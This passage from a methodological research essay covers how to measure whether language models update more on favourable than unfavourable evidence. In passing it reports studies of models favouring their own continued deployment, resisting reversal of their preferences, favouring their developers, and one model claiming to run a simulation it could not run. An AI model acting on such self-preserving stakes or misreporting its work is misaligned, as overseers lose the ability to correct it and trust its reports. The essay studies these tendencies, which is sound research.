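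For ability and honesty, the model could choose whether a developer should improve it or another model with as many users, so that the public benefits equally either way. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models associate themselves with good things, and that this depends on which model they identify as. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) randomly attributed one model's answers to four different models and asked coding agents to pick the best. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Favouring work attributed to a related model does not show that a model has a stake in being the most capable.

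Evidence on developers shows that the sign can differ between models. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient towards their own developer than towards the others, but they found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. Betley and colleagues asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst, and mentioned a company the user might invest in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, GPT models showed no difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. OpenAI's models were partial in one task and neutral in the other, so a sign established in one setting may not hold elsewhere.

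*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have a stake in their continued deployment. It gave 23 models the same benchmark scores in two roles, once as the deployed system and once as the proposed replacement. It then counted how often each model recommended keeping the deployed system in the first role but replacing it in the second. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Random answers would produce this pattern 25% of the time, but they would produce the opposite pattern just as often, and the opposite pattern was extremely rare, so the roles clearly affected the answers. But the prompt assigned the roles, so the models may have just argued for the side they were given.

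Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models prefer to keep their goals by having them compare possible futures, including some in which one of the model's current preferences had reversed. Larger models disfavoured reversals of their strongest preferences more than smaller models did. So news that training will leave those preferences unchanged would be favourable, at least for large models. However, the models were choosing between descriptions, and the researchers do not claim that they resist actual changes.

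In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to choose between tasks and then start the one they chose, so their choices had real consequences for them. The models favoured explaining concepts over recommending products, and chose shorter versions of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. An experimenter could therefore give a model uncertain evidence about which task comes next.

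An assigned payoff is the easiest stake to control, because the experimenter can attach it to either outcome. Betley and colleagues asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median answer when no donation was involved, and the researchers varied which side led to the good cause. About 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the side that led to the good cause, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6.

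Naming a stake in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model has it. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments with ten models and found no strong match with the human results. One of the original experiments motivated people by warning them that they would have to justify their party affiliation, which is unlikely to motivate a model with no party.

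### Five things that resemble favourable news

News that is good for a model is usually attractive for other reasons too, and any of them could produce an asymmetry. News that a model is less capable and therefore safer is attractive in some ways but not others. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into computer systems without help. A screening test that is right 80% of the time indicates that it can't, and this result has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of "lacks the ability". The table shows whether that result counts as good news.

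| Basis for the sign | Is "lacks the ability" good news? |
|---|---|
| The model's relative ability | No |
| The model's safety | Yes |
| Continued deployment | Yes, if the developer withdraws models that have the ability |
| Pleasant wording | No for "failed the hacking test", yes for "passed the safety check" |
| Good for the user | No, if the user wants help testing a company's defences |
| Good for the world | Yes |
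| Agreement with its earlier answer | Yes, if it already thought this more likely than not |
| What training rewards it for saying | Yes, if training rewards claims of being harmless |

Wording alone can affect a model's choices. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about two "zones" with meaningless names. While a model wrote about one zone, they added a pattern to its activations, derived from pleasant and unpleasant passages. They then removed the pattern and asked which zone the model would continue in. Positive patterns made the text more pleasant, and the text alone made the model more likely to choose that zone. In five of seven models, the pattern also left a hidden trace that affected the choice when the visible text was identical.

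The hidden effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the models seem to have treated pleasantness as a property of the zone rather than as something good happening to them. An experiment on belief updating should word each result both pleasantly and unpleasantly, and include versions about another model.

The model's preferences are harder to separate from the user's interests. Betley and colleagues asked models to rate 100 leisure activities, and later to choose randomly between pairs of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's supposedly random choices had a correlation of 0.82 with its ratings. These ratings usually explained the choices better than separate ratings of what was best for the user, but the two sets of ratings were so highly correlated that the researchers couldn't rule out that the models were choosing what was best for the user. Wang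 and colleagues found that models avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not welcome. A model might therefore underreact to a failed test of its code because the failure will disappoint the user. In a version where the user has bet that the code will fail, the failure is bad news about the model's work but good news for the user.

Many stakes, including the donation bet, also involve the good of the world. Thaler's participants favoured good news about their own performance but not about cancer survival, so good news about oneself and good news about the world can affect people differently. A neutral control in which the model judges another model's code helps separate the two, because working code is equally useful whoever wrote it.

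When a model is told that its earlier answer was right, the news is usually both favourable and expected, because the model usually chose an answer it rated as likely. To separate the two, the experimenter needs cases where the model assigns a low probability to its own answer being right, such as a guess on a hard question with several options. A report that the guess was right is then favourable but contradicts the model's prior.

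Training can also change what a model says about an outcome without changing what it chooses. Migliarini and colleagues argue that asking models directly whether they want to survive is uninformative because safety training teaches them to deny it. A model that has learned to sound modest might likewise report only a small rise in confidence after good news about its ability. Learned phrasing is less likely to affect a decision that depends on the probability the model assigns to the outcome, such as whether to send its code for another check. Comparing the model's reports with its decisions therefore separates a habit of speech from a preference, but it doesn't show that the preference arose independently of training, because training shapes choices too.

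If an experiment varies these features separately, one regression can estimate their effects. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be 1 when the outcome under study is good in a particular respect, −1 when it is bad and 0 when that respect is irrelevant. The asymmetry term becomes:

(|L|/2) × (A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + …)

Each s also needs a term without |L|, to capture drift. Suppose the outcome is "has the ability", and the true asymmetry is 0.10 for news about the model's ability and 0.06 for news that is good for the world. The total is 0.16 for a useful ability, such as translation, and 0.04 for a dangerous one. The average of the two totals recovers 0.10, and half their difference recovers 0.06. If the two signs agree in 80% of the items and the analyst includes only the sign for ability, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.06, or about 0.14.

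### Are models' preferences stable enough to supply the sign?

Measuring a model's preferences separately could settle which outcome is favourable to it. Mazeika and colleagues showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and made them choose one of each pair, presenting the pairs in both orders. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number representing how much the model prefers it, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is:

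P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model chooses x 92% of the time. Such utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers also calculated that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

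In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested these preferences more strictly. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one. On average, the models passed this test in 59.5% of cases, and the best passed in 80.1%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, but reasoning before answering generally helped in the GPT-5.4 family.

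The regression requires only knowing which of two outcomes is better, not a full ranking. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time, which is encouraging for clear-cut pairs. But the researchers had kept only outcomes whose order was obvious to another model, and had excluded items about the legal rights of AI systems, so their result is little evidence of whether a model would rather be more capable or keep its goals.

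A single sign might also hide conflicting preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that in nearly all cases, one ranking with random noise could not explain the choices of the seven open-weight models they tested. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. If a model favours an outcome in 70% of conversations and its opposite in the other 30%, using a single sign would reduce the measured asymmetry to 40% of its true size. But some models also seemed to have several rankings of cities by population, so a mixture doesn't necessarily reflect competing values.

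The form of the question also affects which preferences a model appears to have. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models stated with the choices they made in context. Stated values matched forced choices better when models could express neutrality or abstain while stating their values. When models could also abstain from the choices, many did, and the correlation between stated values and choices fell to around zero or below. Forced choices can therefore make a model appear to have a preference when it is indifferent. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that models have strong, reproducible preferences, but that seemingly unimportant changes to the question can alter them radically.

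Different measures of the same preference may also disagree. Williams describes a study in which Ren and colleagues asked models which of two conversations had made them happier, and separately asked for a happiness rating of each. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, they would agree on which of two randomly chosen conversations was better only about 66% of the time. Agreement was higher in more capable models.

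This evidence supports using a model's preferences to classify outcomes as favourable or unfavourable when the model chooses consistently across wordings and methods. It doesn't justify assuming a classification for every model and stake.

### Training a belief or a stake into a model

Researchers can also change what a model says about itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set expressed one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. On parts of a questionnaire that the training hadn't covered, the models chose replies expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. General positivity or negativity explained only part of the change.

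The training also affected unrelated tasks. When Wu and colleagues asked factual questions that the models could answer correctly, the models trained to present themselves as incapable replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those trained to present themselves as capable.

These methods change the prior and leave open whether competence is favourable to the model. They could still help separate favourable news from expected news. A report of success should agree with the prior of a model trained to consider itself capable and contradict the prior of one trained to consider itself incapable. However, the training also shifted judgements about other people by similar amounts, so its effect was not limited to beliefs about the self. It may also have changed the models' preferences, which the experimenter would have to measure again.

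Training a model to prefer one outcome would make it clearer which news is favourable. In their maze experiment, Han and colleagues chose which emoji brought the reward. A follow-up could give the model a clue about which emoji lies ahead, correct 75% of the time, and ask for a probability. Training a second copy with the rewards reversed would show whether any asymmetry depends on the reward or the emoji. The experimenter would still have to check that the trained model chooses the rewarded emoji when the question is worded differently.

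### Fixing the sign before the test

If an analyst uses the asymmetry to decide which outcome is favourable, the same asymmetry can't also be evidence that the model favours good news. Betley and colleagues inferred several of the values they studied from the biased answers themselves, and acknowledge that this risks attributing the wrong values. Inferring values this way is reasonable when looking for hidden influences on answers, but it would make the regression circular.

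Suppose 20 models have no asymmetry, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the analyst chooses the sign that makes each estimate positive, the average will be about 0.04, with an apparent standard error of only 0.007. Trying several stakes and reporting the most striking result causes a similar problem. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third.

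A less obvious circularity can come from wording. If a model favours the word "pass", it may both choose outcomes containing that word and react more strongly to evidence containing it. The preference test would then appear to confirm the sign, although the word caused both results. Measuring preferences in separate conversations doesn't solve this unless the wording also differs.

The following procedure, which is a proposal and not an established standard, fixes the sign before any updating data exist:

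1. Choose one main stake. Write down both outcomes and record how each of the five look-alikes applies to them.
2. In new conversations that contain no evidence and no request for a probability, ask the model to choose between the outcomes. Use several wordings and both orders, and allow it to express indifference.
3. Measure the preference in another way, preferably with a choice that has consequences. For example, see whether the model accepts a longer task to obtain the outcome.
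4. Strengthen and weaken the outcome, as Ajayi and colleagues did. The model should choose stronger versions at least as often.
5. Assign a sign only if the measures agree and the model chooses the same outcome in, say, at least 80% of its answers under every wording. Treat consistent indifference as a possible neutral control, and exclude unstable cases from the main test.
6. Register the sign, the exclusions and the analysis publicly, then run the updating experiment with new wordings. Repeat the preference test for each new version of the model.

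The 80% threshold is a matter of judgement. With 100 answers per wording, an observed rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. If the other 20% reflect a real reversal of preference, the measured asymmetry will be about 60% of its true size, so the experiment needs enough answers to detect the smaller effect.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar checks for claims about what is good or bad for a model. They include whether several measures agree and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. For models trained to have such a state, another check is whether the model still differs from its original version when both see the same conversation history. This last check would suit the maze experiment because it separates a stake the model acquired in training from the effect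 of the text in the prompt.

Some models may not show a stable preference on any of the eight stakes. The regression could still show whether they respond more strongly to evidence for one labelled outcome than for the other, but the analyst would have no grounds for calling either outcome favourable.

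## Should the prior and the posterior be elicited in one conversation or in separate ones?

Human participants remember the prior they reported when they give the posterior, but a language model called through a programming interface starts every conversation afresh. The experimenter can therefore choose whether the model sees its prior, by asking for both answers in one conversation or in separate ones. That choice can change the estimated weights by far more than the 0.068 asymmetry that Mobius and colleagues found in people.

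### Three designs

Suppose a model has written some code, and the experimenter has the checker that is right 75% of the time.

In the one-conversation design, the experimenter shows the model its code and asks for the probability that the code works. The model answers, say, 60%. The experimenter then adds the checker's verdict to the same conversation and asks again. When the model gives this second answer, it can still see the first, which is used to calculate the prior log-odds.

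In the separate-conversations design, one conversation contains the code and the question, and a new one contains the code, the verdict and the question. The prior log-odds come from the model's answer without the verdict. The regression assumes that the model would have started from the same prior in the second conversation, although it never stated one there.

In the supplied-prior design, the experimenter tells the model that 60% of comparable programs work, gives it the verdict and asks for a single probability. The prior log-odds are calculated from the experimenter's 60%, whether or not the model accepts that figure.

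Each design has typical errors, which affect the coefficients differently. Take a model that is otherwise Bayesian. In one conversation it might anchor on its first number, so that its second answer is a compromise between that number and the correct one. If w is the weight on the first number, then in log-odds:

posterior = (1 − w) × (prior + L) + w × prior = prior + (1 − w) × L

The regression returns δ = 1 and β_F = β_U = 1 − w, so anchoring looks exactly like conservatism.

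With separate conversations, the model might start the second with log-odds that differ from the recorded prior by some amount d. If the analyst fixes δ at 1 and leaves out the constant, β_F appears to be 1 + d/|L| and β_U appears to be 1 − d/|L|, even if both are really 1. With this checker, a d of 0.2 (the difference in log-odds between 60% and 64.7%) creates a false asymmetry of 0.36.

With a supplied prior, the model might give the experimenter's number a weight of m and its own opinion a weight of 1 − m:

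posterior = m × supplied prior + (1 − m) × own opinion + L

Here δ equals m, and the model's own unstated estimate of the probability that its code works acts as drift. If m is 0.8 and that estimate is 80%, every answer is shifted up by 0.28 in log-odds. In a regression without a constant, this shift would look like an asymmetry of 0.50. The shift may be justified, because a model that can read the code has more information than the base rate for comparable programs.

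| Design | What can go wrong | Effect on δ | Effect on β_F and β_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Anchoring on the first number | None | Both fall |
| One conversation | Defending the first answer | Rises if priors lie on both sides of 50% | If all priors favour the good outcome, β_F rises and β_U falls |
| One conversation | Yielding to whoever supplies the signal | None, or a fall | Both rise, or only β_U if the model yields mainly to criticism |
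| Separate conversations | A different starting point in the second | None if the difference is constant | One rises and the other falls |
| Separate conversations | Random variation in the recorded prior | Falls | One may rise and the other fall if priors lean one way |
| Supplied prior | The model keeps its own opinion | Falls | One rises and the other falls |
| Supplied prior | The model calculates Bayes' rule | Moves to 1 | Both move to 1 |

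The entries for β_F and β_U assume a regression without a constant. Adding a constant and using several signal strengths removes the effects of a constant shift.

### When a model can see its earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested the effect of a visible answer directly. They asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a city, and recorded the probability they assigned to each. A second prompt repeated the exchange, either with the model's answer visible or with "xx" in its place. It also described a fictional adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, that supported the model's answer, opposed it or gave no answer. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

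The researchers compared the model's final confidence in its original answer with that of an ideal Bayesian who had the same prior and believed the stated accuracy. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, where a positive number means the model was more confident than the Bayesian.

| Model | Original answer | No advice | Supporting advice | Opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
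| Gemma 3 12B | Hidden | 0.1 | 5.1 | −30.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Shown | 21.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hidden | −7.9 | 2.7 | −33.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Shown | 14.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Hidden | −15.4 | −1.5 | −31.2 |
| GPT-4o | Shown | 13.6 | 4.7 | −25.0 |

Gemma 3 12B lost far too much confidence after opposing advice when its first answer was hidden, and too little when the answer was visible. An experimenter who used only the one-conversation design, which leaves the answer visible, would therefore conclude that the model underreacts to opposing advice, while one who hid the answer would conclude that it overreacts.

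The column without advice explains much of the reversal. Showing Gemma 3 12B its own answer raised its confidence by 21 points, although this gave it no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was shown and in 32.5% when it was hidden. The gap was similar for the reasoning model o1-preview, at 18.1% and 42.6%.

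The model did more than copy the answer it was shown. In an easier task, the researchers replaced its correct answer with a wrong one, and it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. The bias also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size (the model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden). Anchoring alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of a visible answer, since an anchor should work whoever supplied it.

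### How much more did opposing advice count?

The researchers divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule required. When the models could not see their answers, the ratios for opposing and supporting advice were 2.58 and 1.10 for Gemma 3 12B, 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. When Gemma 3 12B could see its answer, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after the researchers corrected for the boost from seeing it. They conclude that models are oversensitive to contradiction, perhaps because training on human feedback makes them too deferential.

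These ratios compare changes in probability, so they are not β_F and β_U. Consider a model that is 90% confident and receives advice that is right 80% of the time. A Bayesian's confidence would rise by 7.3 points after supporting advice and fall by 20.8 after opposing advice. Since the model's confidence can rise by at most 10 points, its ratio for supporting advice cannot exceed 1.37. A model that gave both kinds of advice an evidence weight of 2 would have ratios of 1.28 for supporting advice and 2.60 for opposing advice, so it would appear to react much more strongly to opposition.

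From this starting point, the ratios for Gemma 3 12B correspond to weights of about 1.2 on supporting advice and 2.0 on opposing advice. The remaining asymmetry depends on small differences in final confidence near 100%. After supporting advice, a final confidence of 98.0% implies a weight of 1.2, while 99.3% implies a weight of 2. The overreaction to opposing advice is well established, but its size relative to the reaction to supporting advice is uncertain without a regression in log-odds.

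The overreaction was also greatest for weak advice. A Bayesian would switch answers when the adviser's accuracy exceeded its own confidence. When its earlier answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not until its confidence reached 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60% and 96% for one with 70%. If δ was 1, the 60% adviser moved the log-odds by about 2.4, six times the Bayesian amount, and the 70% adviser by 3.2, nearly four times. The 50% adviser should have had no effect. In the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, by contrast, 96% of people ignored an uninformative card.

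GPT-4o's results need a further correction. When its answer was hidden and it received no advice, its confidence still fell by 15.4 points, half as much as the excess fall after opposing advice. Something about the second prompt lowered its confidence regardless of the evidence, and the published ratios for hidden answers were calculated without subtracting this drop.

Almost every favourable signal also agreed with the prior, so we can't tell from these results whether the models responded to bad news or to contradiction, even if being right is favourable to a model.

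### Evidence from later experiments

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven open-weight models the same evidence both as a running conversation and as a fresh prompt containing everything so far. In a coin-flipping task, the two formats produced visibly different beliefs in small models, and the gap shrank as models grew, up to the largest at 70 billion parameters. In another task, where models judged who was at fault in a dispute, they favoured the person describing it more when talking to that person than when reading the same account. A conversation can therefore make a model partial to the user, and an experimenter who presents a signal as the user's opinion may measure this partiality instead of how the model weighs evidence.

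Simply repeating a question can also shift the answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in sequence. Its average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. The one-conversation design takes both measurements during that early drift.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used separate calls for priors and posteriors, and tested 15 model configurations, including newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model judged how likely a statement about a scene was, then judged it again with an added sentence that made the statement more or less likely. All 15 moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. For 13 of them, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller when the added sentence began "Someone said that" than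 when it was presented as something the model had learned. Because the added sentences have no known likelihood ratio, these results can't show whether the models updated too much or too little. The experiment also didn't vary whether the models could see their priors, so it doesn't test for the choice-supportive bias.

### Do separate conversations share a prior?

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested whether probabilities from separate conversations are consistent with each other. It used 30 sets of forecasting questions, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, a more demanding version of an event can't be likelier than a less demanding one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question had its own conversation, the three models broke the rules in more than half the cases for almost every combination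 of model and rule. When all the questions in a set were asked in one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Some of the inconsistencies were large. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88% probability that it would not. It put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, but at 10% when the death toll was worded as "four figures". The difference between 3% and 10% is 1.28 in log-odds, more than the 1.10 that a verdict from the checker is worth.

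*From Prompts to Posteriors* counted any deviation as a violation, so two descriptions of one event failed the test even if the model's answers were 30% and 31%. Its settings also allowed answers to vary randomly. Averaging many answers to each question would remove this random variation, but not a consistent effect of the wording.

Coherence within a conversation is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model with its earlier answer of 35% in context only has to subtract from 100 to pass the first test. Passing shows that the model can apply the rule, but the 35% may still be an arbitrary number that a new conversation would not reproduce.

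For the regression, the effect of an unreliable prior is quite specific. Suppose the model judges the same code in two new conversations, one with a pass and one with a fail. In log-odds:

answer after pass − answer after fail = 2b × |L|

answer after pass + answer after fail = 2 × (c + δ × prior) + A × |L|

The prior cancels in the difference, so an experimenter can estimate the mean evidence weight b without asking for a prior. Jhang used the same cancellation in percentage points. The asymmetry A appears only in the sum, together with the prior, so any error in the prior causes an error in the estimate of A.

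The experimenter can reduce this error by making the contexts as similar as possible. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to do this. The researchers had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked for the number in a copy of the conversation, which they then discarded. GPT-4o's choice changed in 43% of turns on average. An opinion about code is probably steadier than an arbitrary secret, because the model can work it out again from the code. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model carries an unwritten number from one turn to the next.

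The same branching method can elicit a prior. The experimenter copies the conversation just before the signal, asks for the prior in one copy and then discards that copy. In a second copy, the model receives the signal and gives its posterior. Both answers follow the same history, but the model doesn't see its prior answer when it gives the posterior. In a third copy, the experimenter replaces the signal with a message that contains no information, and the change from the prior estimates d directly. Kumaran and colleagues' condition with hidden answers and no advice did nearly the same, and the results ranged from almost zero for Gemma 3 12B to 15.4 points for GPT-4o.

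### Supplied priors and visible reasoning

Supplying the prior avoids unstable answers and makes δ easy to estimate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gave models base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and a positive result from a test that detects 90% of cases and has a false-positive rate of 10%. The correct answers are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. Plotting a model's answers against the base rates, both in log-odds, gives a line with slope δ. The height of the line at a base rate of 50% is β × ln 9 plus any drift. All the test results were positive, so this version can't compare good news with bad.

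The disadvantage is that the task becomes an arithmetic exercise. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Gemma 4 31B had to identify a fictional protein from a measurement. The prompt gave equal priors and all the relevant distributions. Only two of the four candidates remained plausible, and the correct probability for the likelier one was 0.967. With reasoning off, the model answered 0.643, which corresponds to an evidence weight of 0.17 for the comparison between the two. With reasoning on and the same prompt, it wrote out the likelihoods, applied Bayes' rule and answered 0.967, a weight of 1.

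This method can fail when the likelihoods have no simple formula. In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running a simulation it could not run, and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. With access to code, it ran the simulation and answered 27%. But updating on the checker's verdict takes only a multiplication, so a current reasoning model that trusts the stated reliability will probably give answers that yield δ = β_F = β_U = 1, whatever its stake.

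A stake could still affect which numbers the model puts into the calculation. For example, a model might take a pass at face value but reason that a fail could be due to a badly written test, and so treat the checker as only 65% reliable when it reports a fail. Its arithmetic would be correct, but its β_U would be 0.56. The experimenter should therefore keep the reasoning text and note where the model departs from the stated reliability. Running the experiment with and without reasoning also separates a model's immediate reaction to evidence from its ability to calculate.

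Models may ignore the prior if the evidence dominates the prompt. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), GPT-4o initially gave the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan an average probability of 0.96. This fell to 0.51 with experimental evidence in the prompt, whereas combining the prior and the evidence by an explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. *AutoDiscovery* interprets the fall as complete neglect of the prior, but this is a single example, and overweighting the evidence could produce the same result.

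### Stated numbers, repeated answers and token probabilities

In any of the three designs, an experimenter can obtain a probability by asking the model for a percentage, by asking it a yes-or-no question many times and calculating the share of yeses, or by reading the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next token (the unit of text it generates). If the model answers immediately and its settings leave the probabilities unchanged, the share of yeses converges on the token probability. If it reasons first, only repeated runs capture how the conclusion varies with the reasoning.

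The methods can disagree sharply. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics about the mental health of hospital workers. In a multiple-choice question, the model assigned 99.96% probability to 11%, the correct figure for anxiety. In an open-ended reply based on the same statistics, it first named anxiety as the most likely condition, then calculated that burnout was more common, at 14.6%. Token probabilities at the start of that reply would have reflected the model's initial answer rather than the one it calculated a few lines later.

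Small models' stated percentages are often nearly useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better. Newer models also often answer 0% or 100%. These answers have infinite log-odds, and further evidence in the same direction can't move them. Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced such answers in all 15 configurations, but also made the answers less sensitive to the evidence in some of them.

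*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among repeated answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but cost ten times as much. Agreement is still a coarse measure in log-odds. With 100 answers and a true probability of 90%, its standard error is 0.33, several times the asymmetry measured in humans. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that whether stated or token confidence looks better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

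Token probabilities, like stated ones, can be on the wrong scale. Kumaran and colleagues divided Gemma 3 12B's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, by 3.3 so that its confidence would match its accuracy. Without this adjustment, β_F, β_U and the asymmetry, A, would all have been 3.3 times as large, so an analyst who uses token probabilities should report the relative asymmetry, A/b, as well as A.

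For capable models, a stated percentage is a reasonable main measure, because Smolin and Wilder found that it predicted most of these models' other answers. Experimenters should not also ask the model for the strength of the evidence, because in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite, which makes L unusable.

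### Running at least two designs

Every design has serious errors, but the errors differ enough for a comparison to be informative. A reasonable minimum is to run both the branching version of separate conversations and the version with a supplied prior. The branching version tests an opinion the model formed itself, and the supplied prior removes uncertainty about where the model started. Both should use the same questions, signal strengths and method of obtaining probabilities, and include messages with no information. The experimenter should name one as the main design before seeing any results.

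If the model will be used in long conversations where it can see its earlier judgements, the experiment should also include the one-conversation design, because any effect of a visible answer will also occur in use. To identify the cause, the experimenter can attribute the visible number to another model, as Kumaran and colleagues did with answers, or describe it as the output of a random-number generator, as Jhang did in a separate test of anchoring. The effect is anchoring if it remains with a random number, and a bias towards the model's own answers if it appears only with the model's own number.

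An asymmetry that appears in both the branching and supplied-prior designs is unlikely to come from an unstable prior. If it appears only with branching, the experimenter should first check the messages with no information for a difference in starting points. If it appears only when the prior and posterior are elicited in one conversation, it may depend on the model seeing its earlier answer. The report should give δ, β_F and β_U for each design separately. If one design gave an asymmetry of 0.15 and another −0.15, the average would be zero, even though the model's treatment of evidence depended heavily on whether it could see its earlier answer.

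## How should the regression be estimated on a model's answers?

The log-odds regression treats every recorded prior as exact. But a model that gets the same question in two new conversations may answer 60% in one and 66% in the other. This random variation biases the estimate of δ and can also produce an apparent asymmetry when the model has none.

### Noise in the reported prior

Random error in an explanatory variable biases its coefficient towards zero. This happens with the reported priors because the random part of their variation is unrelated to the posteriors. If 80% of the variance in the reported priors reflects real differences and the true δ is 1, the regression will estimate δ at about 0.8.

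The error then spreads to the evidence weights. Suppose a perfectly Bayesian model has priors that average 0.85 in log-odds, or 70%, and every signal is right 75% of the time. A δ of 0.8 accounts for only 0.68 of the average prior, which leaves 0.17 unexplained in every posterior. In a regression without a constant, the evidence terms absorb it. The model seems to move by 1.27 after good news instead of 1.10, so β_F is 1.15. After bad news it seems to move by only 0.93, so β_U is 0.85. The result is a false asymmetry of +0.31. In general, if r is the genuine share of the variance:

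false asymmetry = 2 × (1 − r) × δ × average prior / |L|

Estimating δ freely is safe only if the priors are accurate or average 50%, as mirrored priors do. Fixing δ at 1 isn't a safe alternative, because base-rate neglect then causes the opposite error.

The simplest remedy is to ask for each prior many times, in separate conversations, and average the answers in log-odds. In the same example, averaging has these effects:

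| Answers averaged for each prior | Estimated δ | False asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Even with five answers, the false asymmetry is as large as the 0.068 that Mobius and colleagues found in students. The answers should also come from several wordings of the question. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that some research software stores a model's reply and returns it again for an identical request, which makes the answers look perfectly consistent.

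Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, makes answers more consistent but not more accurate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so its chance of answering each question correctly becomes 0 or 1. This removes the random variation within each question but triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce.

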